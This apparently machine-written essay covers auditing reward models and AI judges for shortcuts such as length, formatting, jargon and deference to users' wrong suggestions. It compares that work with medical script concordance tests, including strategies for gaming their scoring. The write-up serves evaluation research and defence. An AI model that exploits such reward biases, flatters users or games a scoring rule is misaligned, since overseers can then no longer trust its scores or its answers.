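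On a test set in which the correct answer is always longer, this reward model would have perfect accuracy. The verdicts alone would not reveal the problem, but the margins would, because they grow with d. An auditor who has the scores should therefore analyse them as well as counting the correct verdicts.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this kind of analysis to human raters, whose preferences reward models learn to predict. In the public dataset they used, 1,396 people said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and safety, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, the largest difference for any feature, although the survey had never asked about length. The corresponding difference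 was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and almost zero for cautionary phrases.

People who said they cared more about a quality gave the text feature meant to measure it only 0.08 points more weight on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they did favour, by 0.93 points, responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. The raters therefore knew more about their own preferences than one would conclude from the text features. The factuality feature, for example, was a crude count of numbers and capitalised words. An auditor who finds that a reward model gives "factuality" little weight should likewise check whether the feature measures factuality.

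### Features that occur together

Suppose every correct answer in the test set is exactly 50 words longer than the wrong one. Every margin in the example is then 1.8, and three equations fit perfectly: m = 0.8 + 0.02d, m = 1.8 and m = 0.036d. The second implies that length has no effect on the reward model's scores, and the third implies that only length has an effect. More data of this kind can't show which equation is right. Features are rarely correlated this perfectly in practice, but the more closely they correlate, the less precisely a regression can separate their effects.

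The weights can also mislead when the auditor measures the wrong features. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave an example in which a cue receives a large weight even if the clinician never saw it. Hoffman's numbers also fit an invented reward model that responds only to the number of useful words in a response. The auditor measures total length and the amount of padding, but not useful words. If useful words and padding vary equally and independently, the score could correlate 0.4 with length and 0 with padding. The regression would then give length a weight of 0.8 and padding −0.57. The auditor would conclude that the model rewards length and penalizes padding, although padding has no effect on its scores.

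*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that, within a typical question, all six judges tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model's answers, at about 520 characters, scored no better on average than another's at about 230 (0.868 against 0.875). The paper concludes that the judges were rewarding completeness, since answers that meet more of the marking criteria also tend to be longer. This is plausible, but the averages could also be this close if the judges favoured length and the terser model wrote better answers.

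*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, found that longer responses received higher flattery scores in most categories. It similarly leaves open whether the judges associated length with flattery or praise made the responses longer. The paper recommends that future studies hold length fixed by design.

Evans and colleagues avoided much of this problem by inventing patients whose cues were nearly independent. But *Clinical Judgement Analysis*, the Brunswik Society's report on a 2002 meeting, notes that such cases lose the patterns doctors are used to, and that researchers must check for each new set whether doctors judge paper patients as they judge real ones. Written responses are even harder to build this way, because nobody can draw a length, a tone and a set of facts at random and combine them into a sensible answer, so auditors usually start from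 a real response and edit it.

### Editing one feature at a time

A controlled edit works like a label swap, except that the auditor changes the response itself, altering its length, format or tone but not its content. In the worked example, adding 50 words of padding to the correct answer raises the margin by 1.0, regardless of how length correlates with correctness in the test set.

*DynaCF* (2026) defines two measures for such edits, one for how much the margin changes and one for whether the preference flips. Suppose an auditor trims the longer correct answer until both answers have the same length. The margin falls from 1.8 to 0.8, but the verdict stays the same. If the auditor trims another 50 words without removing any content, the margin falls to −0.2 and the verdict flips. Counting only flips would miss the effect of the first edit, which had already shown the reward model's preference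 for length.

Auditors usually have a language model make the edits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instructs the model not to correct mistakes, add facts or restructure sentences, but models don't always comply. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typos even when told to change only the target feature. *RATE* therefore rewrites each response twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Both rewrites contain the same accidental improvements, so these cancel out.

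To test this, they took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also fixed the spelling. Someone comparing only these two scores would conclude that the vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the estimates from single rewrites became more misleading as the researchers added errors, while those from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

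Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses had shown. They conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact. But the correction assumes that the accidental changes are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length. A model that shortens an answer may drop facts that it cannot restore when it lengthens the answer again.

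Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to make responses longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models and three LLM judges disagreed with the human majority on 39 per cent of the pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

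Sensitivity to a feature isn't always an error. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but the reward models differed from people on only about 15 per cent, because people liked lists too. However, comparing models with people won't reveal a shortcut that both use. Some of the edits also changed the content. In the published example of a longer response, the rewrite adds a recommendation to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, and a judge could reasonably prefer it for that extra detail.

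A test of irrelevant features is also easy to pass for the wrong reason. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be completely insensitive to length. An auditor must therefore also change something that matters and check that the score responds. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this by having a language model degrade one attribute that determines an answer's quality, while changing the rest as little as possible. (Script concordance tests, which come later, add relevant evidence instead.)

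Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how answer length and correctness together affect the choices of five reward models. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An old reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was the wordier version.

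Several newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. All five also penalised doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

Correlations and controlled tests give opposite results for one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B. Its scores rose with response length on a broad benchmark (a correlation of 0.27), yet Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise wordiness. The benchmark covers more than mathematics, which may explain part of the difference, but its longer responses may also simply be better.

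### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor can also look for a feature in a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. Fein and colleagues recorded the final-layer activations for wordy and concise correct answers, averaged each group and took the difference as a direction for wordiness, p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of new responses before the model computed their scores:

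h′ = h − (p · h)p

If the scores change as predicted, the direction was helping to produce them. This is stronger evidence that length affects the scores than finding that the model represents length somewhere. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length on the broad benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

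The same technique reduced the penalty for doubt but failed on agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise get right, the five reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement made them less likely to endorse correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. The models apparently represent deference and legitimate agreement in much the same way, so no single direction isolates deference.

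In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for finer units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared activations for 500 pairs of identically worded responses, one in Markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold type) and the other in plain text. The features that responded most reliably to formatting were concentrated in the first few layers, and one of them reacted to the asterisks that mark bold type. The researchers then switched off ten such features in each of six reward models. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

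| Which answer has the better formatting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1 per cent | 83.0 per cent |
| Neither | 74.2 per cent | 73.1 per cent |
| The wrong one | 46.2 per cent | 53.5 per cent |

The drop in the top row is a good sign, because some of those correct verdicts had depended on formatting. The intervention shrank the gap between the top and bottom rows from 42 points to 30, which doesn't support Sun and colleagues' claim that it eliminates format-based differences. Other features may account for the remaining gap, or the better-formatted answers may differ in other aspects of style.

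A cruder intervention shows why all three rows matter. The researchers subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain responses from one model's activations. Its accuracy rose from 47 to 82 per cent when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell from 89 to 21 per cent when the correct answer did. The model had apparently switched to favouring plain text.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find safety-related features in a reward model, as in *SAFER* (2025), or to build a reward model whose scores can be traced to a few readable features, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025). Researchers still have to interpret these features, and correlated properties can lead them to the wrong interpretation. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found features in a language model that separated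 high-reward from low-reward reasoning. These could have been mistaken for signs of good reasoning, but they mostly tracked whether the solution was finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of the high-reward solutions and 69 per cent of the low-reward ones.

### From average weights to a single verdict

A regression can predict judgements well without describing how anyone reached them. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (2018), a weighted sum of cues explained about 80 per cent of the variation in a typical Irish doctor's ratings of back pain, but that doesn't mean the doctors reached their ratings by adding up cues. Hoffman took the same view and treated the equation as a description of the consistent relationship between information and judgement.

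Weights are also averages. Suppose a reward model adds 1.6 for correctness on half of all questions and nothing on the other half, where it scores the shorter answer higher. A regression over all the questions would give correctness a substantial average weight of 0.8. But if the leap-year question falls in the second half, the model will choose the correct answer because it is shorter, which is unsound reasoning that the average weight doesn't show.

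Editing that case would expose the problem. An auditor could add 29 February to the steps in response B, without changing its length, so that it also arrives at three days. If the margin between the two responses doesn't change, correctness played no part in the verdict. If the margin shrinks, the model responded to the answer, but it may only have memorised that "three" goes with this question. The auditor would then have to ask about a different year, such as 2100, which is not a leap year, so the answer is two.

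## Script concordance testing in medicine

A script concordance test measures how one new finding changes an examinee's clinical judgment, much as an auditor edits a case to see how far one change moves an AI judge's verdict. Examinees receive a possible diagnosis and one new finding about the patient, and rate how much more or less likely the diagnosis has become. They score well when their answers match those of a panel of experienced clinicians. The test assesses one step in the reasoning instead of the final diagnosis, but it records only a number for that step, so an examinee can still give the right number for a wrong reason.

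### How a question works

Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, a guide for medical educators, give the example of a 58-year-old woman who has had bouts of vertigo for two weeks and feels well between them. The question has three parts:

- If you were thinking of: benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (a disorder of the inner ear)
- And then you find: each bout lasts 30 minutes
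- This diagnosis becomes: a number from −2 (all but excluded) through −1 (less likely), 0 (unchanged) and +1 (more likely) to +2 (all but certain)

Other questions have the same form but concern ordering a test or starting a treatment. The case deliberately leaves out some information so that more than one diagnosis remains reasonable. An answer of 0 means the finding makes no difference. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) stress in *Script Concordance Tests* that it does not mean "I don't know", because it takes experience to recognise that a finding is irrelevant.

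The format is based on the theory of illness scripts, which are clinicians' stored pictures of diseases. When a young woman has a severe headache on one side, a doctor thinks of the migraine script and expects nausea and sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever and a stiff neck, which fit migraine badly, the doctor thinks of the meningitis script. Each new finding supports a script, counts against it or does neither, and the five-point scale is meant to capture that judgement. In one experiment, people answered faster when a finding was highly typical of the suggested diagnosis or incompatible with it than when it was merely unusual. This fits the theory, but people would probably answer clear-cut questions faster even if the theory were wrong.

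Because the examiner supplies both the diagnosis and the finding, the test can't show whether the examinee would have thought of either. A student who wrote about a man's chest pain without ever considering a tear in the aorta might still do well on a question that mentions one. Lubarsky and colleagues accept this limit. They even call it misleading to say the test evaluates clinical reasoning, since it captures only one specific outcome of that process.

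### Turning experts' answers into a key

No question has a single correct answer. The panel members take the test themselves, and their answers determine how much each option is worth:

credit = experts who chose the answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, work through the case of ten experts who mostly choose +2:

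| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

An examinee who answers +1 agrees with two experts and earns 2/7, or 0.29. Dividing by seven instead of ten makes the best answer to every question worth 1. The examiner averages the credits over all the questions and multiplies by 100. Experienced clinicians often read the same evidence differently, so the designers gave partial credit to avoid punishing examinees for a reasonable minority view. Even panel members don't score 100, since nobody sides with the majority every time.

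For an important exam, the 2013 guide recommends at least 15 panel members. Having more than 20 adds little, and scores may become unreliable with fewer than ten. Fournier and colleagues advise choosing physicians with good general experience in the field over narrow specialists, because examinees are training to join the profession as a whole. Panel members answer alone and anonymously, under the same conditions as the examinees. They are easy to recruit because the questions resemble their daily work and need no preparation.

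Two clinicians usually write the questions from cases they have seen recently. A test of about 25 cases with three questions each takes about an hour and gives reasonably reliable scores. Examiners then use the panel's answers to sort the questions. If everyone on the panel agrees, the question works like ordinary multiple choice, and if the answers scatter evenly over the scale, it is probably ambiguous. Examiners prefer questions on which most answers cluster around one point and a few fall nearby. After the exam, they also drop questions on which people with high total scores did little or no better than people with low ones. On average, this has removed a quarter of the questions in published tests.

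### Whether scores rise with experience

If the test measures the quality of clinicians' scripts, more experienced people should score higher. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave 90 questions about lung, urological and breast cancer to medical students, residents and specialists in Quebec. After the researchers dropped 20 questions, the students averaged 51.6, the residents 71.2 and the specialists 76.7. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others, was 0.90.

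The comparison behind these results favours the test. Only four of the 70 students had any clinical experience of radiation oncology, and the students took the test straight after a lecture on it, so the 20-point gap between them and the residents may reflect how little they knew about the subject. The specialists' own answers made up the key, and the researchers had removed three specialists for unusually low scores. Dropping questions that didn't fit the rest raises alpha, as does testing novices alongside trained doctors. The comparison between junior residents, who averaged 68.9, and senior residents, who averaged 76.5, is more convincing because neither group had set the key and both had chosen the field.

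The differences were much smaller in general medicine. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, gave the same 40 questions to three groups in Australia:

| Group | People | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year medical students | 105 | 64.9 |
| Registrars training in general practice | 19 | 68.4 |
| Experienced general practitioners | 13 | 70.4 |

The general practitioners scored 5.5 points higher than the students, compared with a gap of 25 points between specialists and students in Quebec. The registrars did not differ significantly from either group. The true gap may be larger, because the students had practised the format and were sitting a real exam, while the doctors were volunteers with nothing at stake. Practice with the format seems to matter a good deal. Wan and colleagues also followed about 550 students from third to fourth year and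 found that their scores rose by 4.9 points, nearly as much as the general practitioners' lead. At another Australian university, sixth-year students who had less practice with such questions scored lower than fifth-year students.

In the 2019 study, the panel of specialists in the relevant disciplines averaged 79.4, nine points above the general practitioners. The specialists may have reasoned better, but they had also written the answer key, and people who share a specialty may share habits of answering that outsiders have no reason to adopt.

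### Reasons behind the credited answers

A rise in scores with experience doesn't show how people chose their answers. In their 2020 study, Wan and colleagues therefore asked 209 third- and fourth-year students to write down their reasoning for every answer on an online practice test. The students gave 2,695 answers to 38 questions, and one of the researchers compared each explanation with the panel's reasoning. The published breakdown covers all but one of the answers:

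| Credit earned | Answers | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,679 | 6 |
| Partial | 700 | 4 |
| None | 315 | 312 |

Only ten of the 2,379 credited answers, or 0.4 per cent, rested on faulty reasoning. The Munich students who diagnosed virtual patients reached 7 per cent of their correct diagnoses through faulty reasoning.

One reason for the low figure is that the questions were simple. Wan and colleagues had changed or dropped any that the panel answered inconsistently. In a typical example, a man has sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, the suggested diagnosis is a blood clot in the lungs, and the new finding is a swollen leg with dilated veins. Anyone who knows that such clots usually start in the leg can answer the question and explain why. A student who doesn't know this is unlikely to give the right number with a wrong explanation.

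The students also had to write their reasons before choosing a number. This guards against explanations invented afterwards, but it changes the task. A student who has just written that leg swelling suggests a clot will naturally pick +1 or +2, whereas in an ordinary script concordance test they might answer on a hunch. The 0.4 per cent figure applies to a test that requires written reasoning first, which most versions don't.

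The figure also depends on the judgement of a single coder, whose categories combined the soundness of the reasoning with the credit earned. The coder therefore had to know which answers the panel endorsed, and may have judged an explanation more leniently when its answer earned credit. An inconsistency also suggests that the counts are not exact. Wan and colleagues report that, on a question about stomach pain, a "significant number" of students assumed that the pain had come back or persisted, and so chose answers that earned nothing. They classify these answers as correct reasoning that led to a choice no expert had made, yet they count only three answers in that category in the whole study.

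An earlier study of Canadian paediatric trainees by Power and colleagues found correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and sound reasoning behind answers that lost marks. The trainees explained their answers after giving them, so guesses were more likely to be apparent. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Wan and colleagues found ten correct answers with incorrect reasoning too, and were the first to measure how often they occur. But Power's results are a reason not to assume that the rate would stay at 0.4 per cent with other questions, or when reasons are given after the answer.

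The second row of the table raises a different problem. Of the 2,369 credited answers with correct reasoning, 696 (29 per cent) earned only partial credit (0.14 or 0.29 instead of 1 in the ten-expert example). By the coder's standard, the reasoning behind these answers was as good as the reasoning behind those that earned full credit, so much of the difference in scores must come from something else, such as whether students preferred +1 or +2. In defence of the test, the scale is supposed to measure how much weight a student gave a finding, which a short explanation may not reveal.

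Interviews with surgeons suggest that the scale measures weight poorly. Gawad (2018), in *Assessing Decision-Making Skills in Surgery*, questioned ten residents and five staff surgeons about their answers and found that people who chose different numbers could have the same rationale. They differed over what 0 meant and over when to choose 2 instead of 1, as Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2020) report in *The cognitive process of test takers when using the script concordance test rating scale*. The wish to appear confident or humble also influenced some answers, according to Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How do cognitive processes influence script concordance test responses?*

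### How far to trust the panel

Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage had made the most damaging criticism some years earlier, in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores* (2013). They reviewed the published tests, reanalysed the scores from one, and concluded that they could not recommend the usual scoring method.

They argued that the method makes the scoring key logically inconsistent. Suppose seven experts think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely, one thinks it makes no difference, and two think it makes the diagnosis less likely. An examinee who answers "less likely" earns 0.29, while one who answers "no difference" earns 0.14 despite being closer to the majority view. If the experts split five against five, two opposite answers both earn full credit. Examiners try to remove questions with such an even split, but questions with a less even split,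 as in the first example, can remain.

Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, objects more generally that the key treats what most experts believe as true and never requires them to defend it. An example in the 2013 guide unintentionally illustrates this. To demonstrate the arithmetic, the guide uses an imaginary panel of 15 for the vertigo question, in which eight choose +1, five +2 and two 0. But attacks of benign paroxysmal positional vertigo usually last less than a minute, so bouts of 30 minutes count against it. An examinee who knew that and answered −1 would get no credit. Real experts would probably do better than this panel, but if they didn't, the scoring rule has no step that would correct their error.

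Lineberry and colleagues also found that researchers had mostly relied on alpha and neglected other sources of error. Alpha measures how consistently people perform across the questions of one test, marked with one key. It doesn't measure whether the same experts would answer the same way again, or whether a second panel would produce the same key. If five of ten new experts chose +1 and four chose +2, the credit for +1 in the earlier example would rise from 0.29 to 1 and the credit for +2 would fall from 1 to 0.8, even if every examinee's answers stayed the same.

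Six years later, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019), in *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, retested the ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had formed the panel for an existing test. Nine months after their first attempt, the experts answered 15 of the cases again, and their new answers agreed only weakly with their earlier ones (weighted kappa 0.33). When they saw other experts' reasoning, they switched their answer 20 per cent of the time. In 89 per cent of the instances where several experts agreed on how a finding affected a proposed action, they had disagreed about how suitable the action was before the finding. Two experts could thus both answer +1 when one was moving from "bad idea" to "possible" and the other from "good idea" to "essential".

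Wan and colleagues reply that these cases were complex and controversial, and that experts vary less on simple ones. That is probably true, but the test is meant to assess reasoning under uncertainty, and simple cases involve less uncertainty.

Experts can also choose a number that doesn't match their own reasons. Perdrix, Pinsault and Dionne (2026), in *Script concordance test issues, the trail of expert calibration*, had 16 experienced physiotherapists justify each of their answers to 21 questions. Of the 336 answers, 37 (11 per cent) seemed inconsistent with the justification. In 20 of these the justification was only incomplete, so the evidence of a mismatch is clearer for the other 17 (5 per cent of all answers). A statistical check for unexpected answers flagged 11 answers. Only three of them were among the 37, and none were among the six most blatant mismatches.

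The statistics did help identify one expert whose answers fitted their justifications but differed sharply from the rest of the panel's on five questions. Two researchers independently reviewed those five answers and judged them clinically wrong. Someone who checked only that each answer followed from its justification would have kept these answers in the scoring key. In the terms used for AI judges, the expert was self-consistent but substantively unsound on these questions.

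### Scoring well by always answering zero

Lineberry and colleagues' best-known finding is that, in the test they reanalysed, someone who chose 0 on the scale for every question, without reading any, would have outscored most of the people who took it properly.

A hypothetical test shows how this can happen. On every question, six of ten experts choose the most popular answer, two choose the answer just below it and two choose the answer just above it. The most popular answer is −1 on a third of the questions, 0 on another third and +1 on the rest.

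| Most popular answer | Credit for answering 0 | Credit for answering +2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The midpoint earns some credit on every question because it is never more than one step from the majority. An extreme answer is close to the majority only when the majority leans the same way. People who readily use the ends of the scale therefore lose marks for their style of answering. Someone who knows this can gain marks by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1.

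Lineberry and colleagues had reanalysed a single test with a panel of only eight. In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis on three published tests with larger panels. Several of these researchers had helped write the 2013 guide, so they had some interest in a reassuring result.

| Test | Mean of actual examinees | Always answering 0 | Random guessing |
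|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

Answering 0 throughout did not beat the average examinee on any of these tests, so the original result was partly a product of the test that Lineberry and colleagues had used. But it did far better than guessing, and on the radiation oncology test it scored slightly higher than the average student's 51.6. An examinee who answered this way would have passed two of the three exams if the pass mark were two standard deviations below the mean, which is a common choice. Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a serious threat to the test's validity.

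The examinees showed no sign of choosing 0 as a trick to raise their scores. They chose it for 22 to 28 per cent of their answers, much like the experts. But Custers points out that a real examinee would use the trick selectively, answering the questions they were sure about and choosing 0 for the rest. That examinee would score higher than one who always answered 0, and their answers would be hard to tell from honest use of the scale.

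### Balancing the questions

The obvious remedy is to include fewer questions on which most experts choose 0. Lubarsky and colleagues removed them one by one from the radiation oncology data. When only six of the 22 such questions remained, always answering 0 gave a score more than two standard deviations below the mean, and alpha had fallen only from 0.90 to 0.87. But the test then has few questions about irrelevant findings, and telling relevant from irrelevant evidence is one of the skills it was designed to assess. Custers adds that students would soon learn that 0 was rarely the best answer and avoid it.

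Test-takers can also raise their scores by avoiding the extreme answers, −2 and +2, and removing these questions doesn't prevent that. *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) simulated this strategy on two sets of questions about lung disease and intensive care. The strategy raised the ten lowest scores by at least one standard deviation on both sets. Giving credit only for the experts' most popular answer did not solve the problem, but increasing the share of questions where that answer was an extreme one to 50 per cent did.

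Wan, Tor and Hudson (2018), in *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items*, tried a similar remedy in real exams. They compared students' actual scores with what they would have earned by pulling every extreme answer in by one point, or by answering 0 throughout. In 2012, before the change, pulling in the extremes would have raised the average in one group of third-year students from 50.2 to 55.6. The reported statistics imply that this group had only 11 members, so it was probably the lowest-scoring tenth of the class. From 2013, the examiners balanced questions with extreme and moderate most popular answers:

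| Strategy, 2013–2016 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Students' actual answers | 57.4 |
| Extreme answers pulled in by one point | 46.7 |
| Always 0 | 23.9 |

Both strategies now lose marks, and always answering 0 earned less than half of what it earned on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined. This is good evidence that careful selection of questions can defeat both strategies. Such selection doesn't make the experts' answers more stable or the choice between +1 and +2 less arbitrary.

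A three-point scale would remove that choice. Lineberry and colleagues recommended one, according to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of exams in German-speaking countries. But guessing yields higher scores when there are fewer options. When Lubarsky and colleagues rescored their three tests on a three-point scale, random answers received between 43.7 and 53.8, up from between 35.8 and 42.6 on the five-point scale.

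Fournier and colleagues observe that when most experts choose −2 or +2, the question often has a clear answer. Balancing a test adds more of these questions, so a balanced test is harder to game partly because it is more like ordinary multiple choice. Script concordance testing was supposed to improve on that format for cases where even experts are unsure.

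## Script concordance tests for language models and AI judges

McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, gave language models the same kind of script concordance test that medical students take. They assembled 750 questions from ten medical datasets, nine of which had never been public, and scored the models against expert panels' answers. They compared the models' scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training).

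Their February 2025 preprint covers four models. The version published later that year in the journal *NEJM AI* covers ten. PcMed Project's summary of that version, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives the scores of five of them.

| Model | Preprint, February 2025 | Journal version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | not tested | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8 | not given |
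| o1-preview | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | not tested | 55.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | not tested | 52.1 |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All the models scored much lower here than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

o3, o1-preview, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy and colleagues were surprised that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, because o1-preview did better on other medical benchmarks. In the later results, three of these four reasoning models scored below GPT-4o, but o3 came first. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't always lower its score.

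Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1, about what an examinee would have earned by answering 0 to every question on the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues reanalysed. The comparison is rough because the questions are different. The models rarely answered 0, so they must have earned their points in another way.

### Extreme answers and the scoring rule

McCoy and colleagues found that the models chose the ends of the scale too often. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the journal version as saying that the reasoning models "Underused the 0 response". About 30 per cent of the questions contained an irrelevant finding. McCoy told The Gateway, a student newspaper, that the models were very bad at ignoring these findings. The newspaper's article, *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, reports that the models treated 90 per cent of them as significant.

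Treating an irrelevant finding as important is a real error, and it could lose a model many points. In the previous section's hypothetical panel, six of ten experts chose the most popular answer and two chose each of the answers next to it. Suppose 0 is the most popular answer to 30 of 100 questions, and a model gets 27 of these wrong. It loses 18 points if it is always one step away from 0 and 27 if it always goes to an extreme. Even if it made no other mistakes, it would score 73 to 82.

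Answering +2 when most experts answer +1 is less clearly an error. The model has the right direction, and its +2 may be equivalent to the experts' +1. Gawad's interviews showed that surgeons with the same rationale could choose different numbers. But on the hypothetical panel, the model would earn 0.33 instead of 1, and would lose 13 points over 20 such questions. Part of the models' deficit may therefore come from the scoring rule.

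Researchers could find out by changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 and rescoring the answers, as Wan and colleagues did with their students. They could also score only whether the model moved in the right direction. Neither the preprint's abstract nor PcMed Project's summary mentions such a check.

A later comparison with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam, is also inconclusive. Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised its MedQA score from 86.4 to 93.0 per cent. On the public part of McCoy and colleagues' benchmark, now called SCT-Bench, its score fell from 77.7 to 74.7 per cent, which was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 also gave more extreme ratings when it reasoned, and overestimated the impact of new findings. If the drop is real, either worse judgement or a different use of the scale could have caused it, and the total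 scores don't show which.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 language models on 87 tasks that involved reading clinical text, and found that step-by-step reasoning tended to lower their accuracy. Those tasks did not use this scoring rule, so the rule is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Changing a diagnosis step by step

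*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring method that is less sensitive to how many experts chose each number. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases based on real patients' notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives new evidence, such as a laboratory result, rates its effect on a diagnosis from −2 to +2, and then ranks all the diagnoses again. Two physicians rated every step independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. The dataset has 2,555 physician annotations, covering 787 steps and the final rankings.

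The researchers measured agreement with the physicians using a weighted kappa. With their weights, it amounts to

κ = 1 − (average distance from the physicians' ratings ÷ average distance expected by chance)

If a model's ratings differ from the physicians' by a third of a point on average, and would differ by one point by chance, kappa is 0.67. Answering +2 when the physicians chose +1 counts a quarter as much as answering +2 when they chose −2, so a model that gets the direction right but exaggerates is penalized relatively little.

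Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models. The latest version of their results, from 2026, includes two models both with and without extended reasoning, which the developers call "thinking".

| Model | Agreement with physicians (κ) | Non-zero ratings | Ratings that fit the model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 354 | 100.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 323 | 98.5 per cent |
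| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 418 | 97.1 per cent |
| Claude 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 737 | 87.4 per cent |

Reasoning made almost no difference to how well the ratings agreed with the physicians'. This would be expected if the scoring rule had caused much of the reasoning models' earlier deficit, although the models and questions also differ. Claude's rankings of the diagnoses matched the physicians' significantly less well with reasoning. Reasoning models did have a clear advantage in a 2026 study, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that presented cases in stages but had fixed answers.

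The third column suggests that reasoning doesn't always make a model less likely to answer 0. Reasoning greatly increased the number of non-zero ratings from Claude but slightly reduced the number from GPT-5.2. The last column measures self-consistency. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it rates a diagnosis as more likely and then moves that diagnosis down its own list.

The physicians often disagreed too, with two of them choosing the same number only 52.6 per cent of the time. Their final rankings of the diagnoses had a correlation of 0.766. The best model's correlation with the consensus was 0.634, so even that model agreed with the consensus less than two physicians agreed with each other. The panel had only three physicians, far fewer than the 2013 guide to script concordance testing recommends.

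When Mehandru and colleagues added a physician's explanation of the new evidence, GPT-5.2's kappa rose from 0.677 to 0.795. They take such gains as a sign that models struggle to update their beliefs even when they have the medical knowledge. But some explanations almost give away the answer by indicating which way the model should revise its judgment, such as the one that pulmonary embolism "is not classically associated with abdominal tenderness". A test for AI judges should therefore supply only the new fact, without explaining why it matters.

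In one published case, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis although some of its ratings along the way moved in the opposite direction from the physicians'. Someone who checked only the diagnosis would have missed the disagreement.

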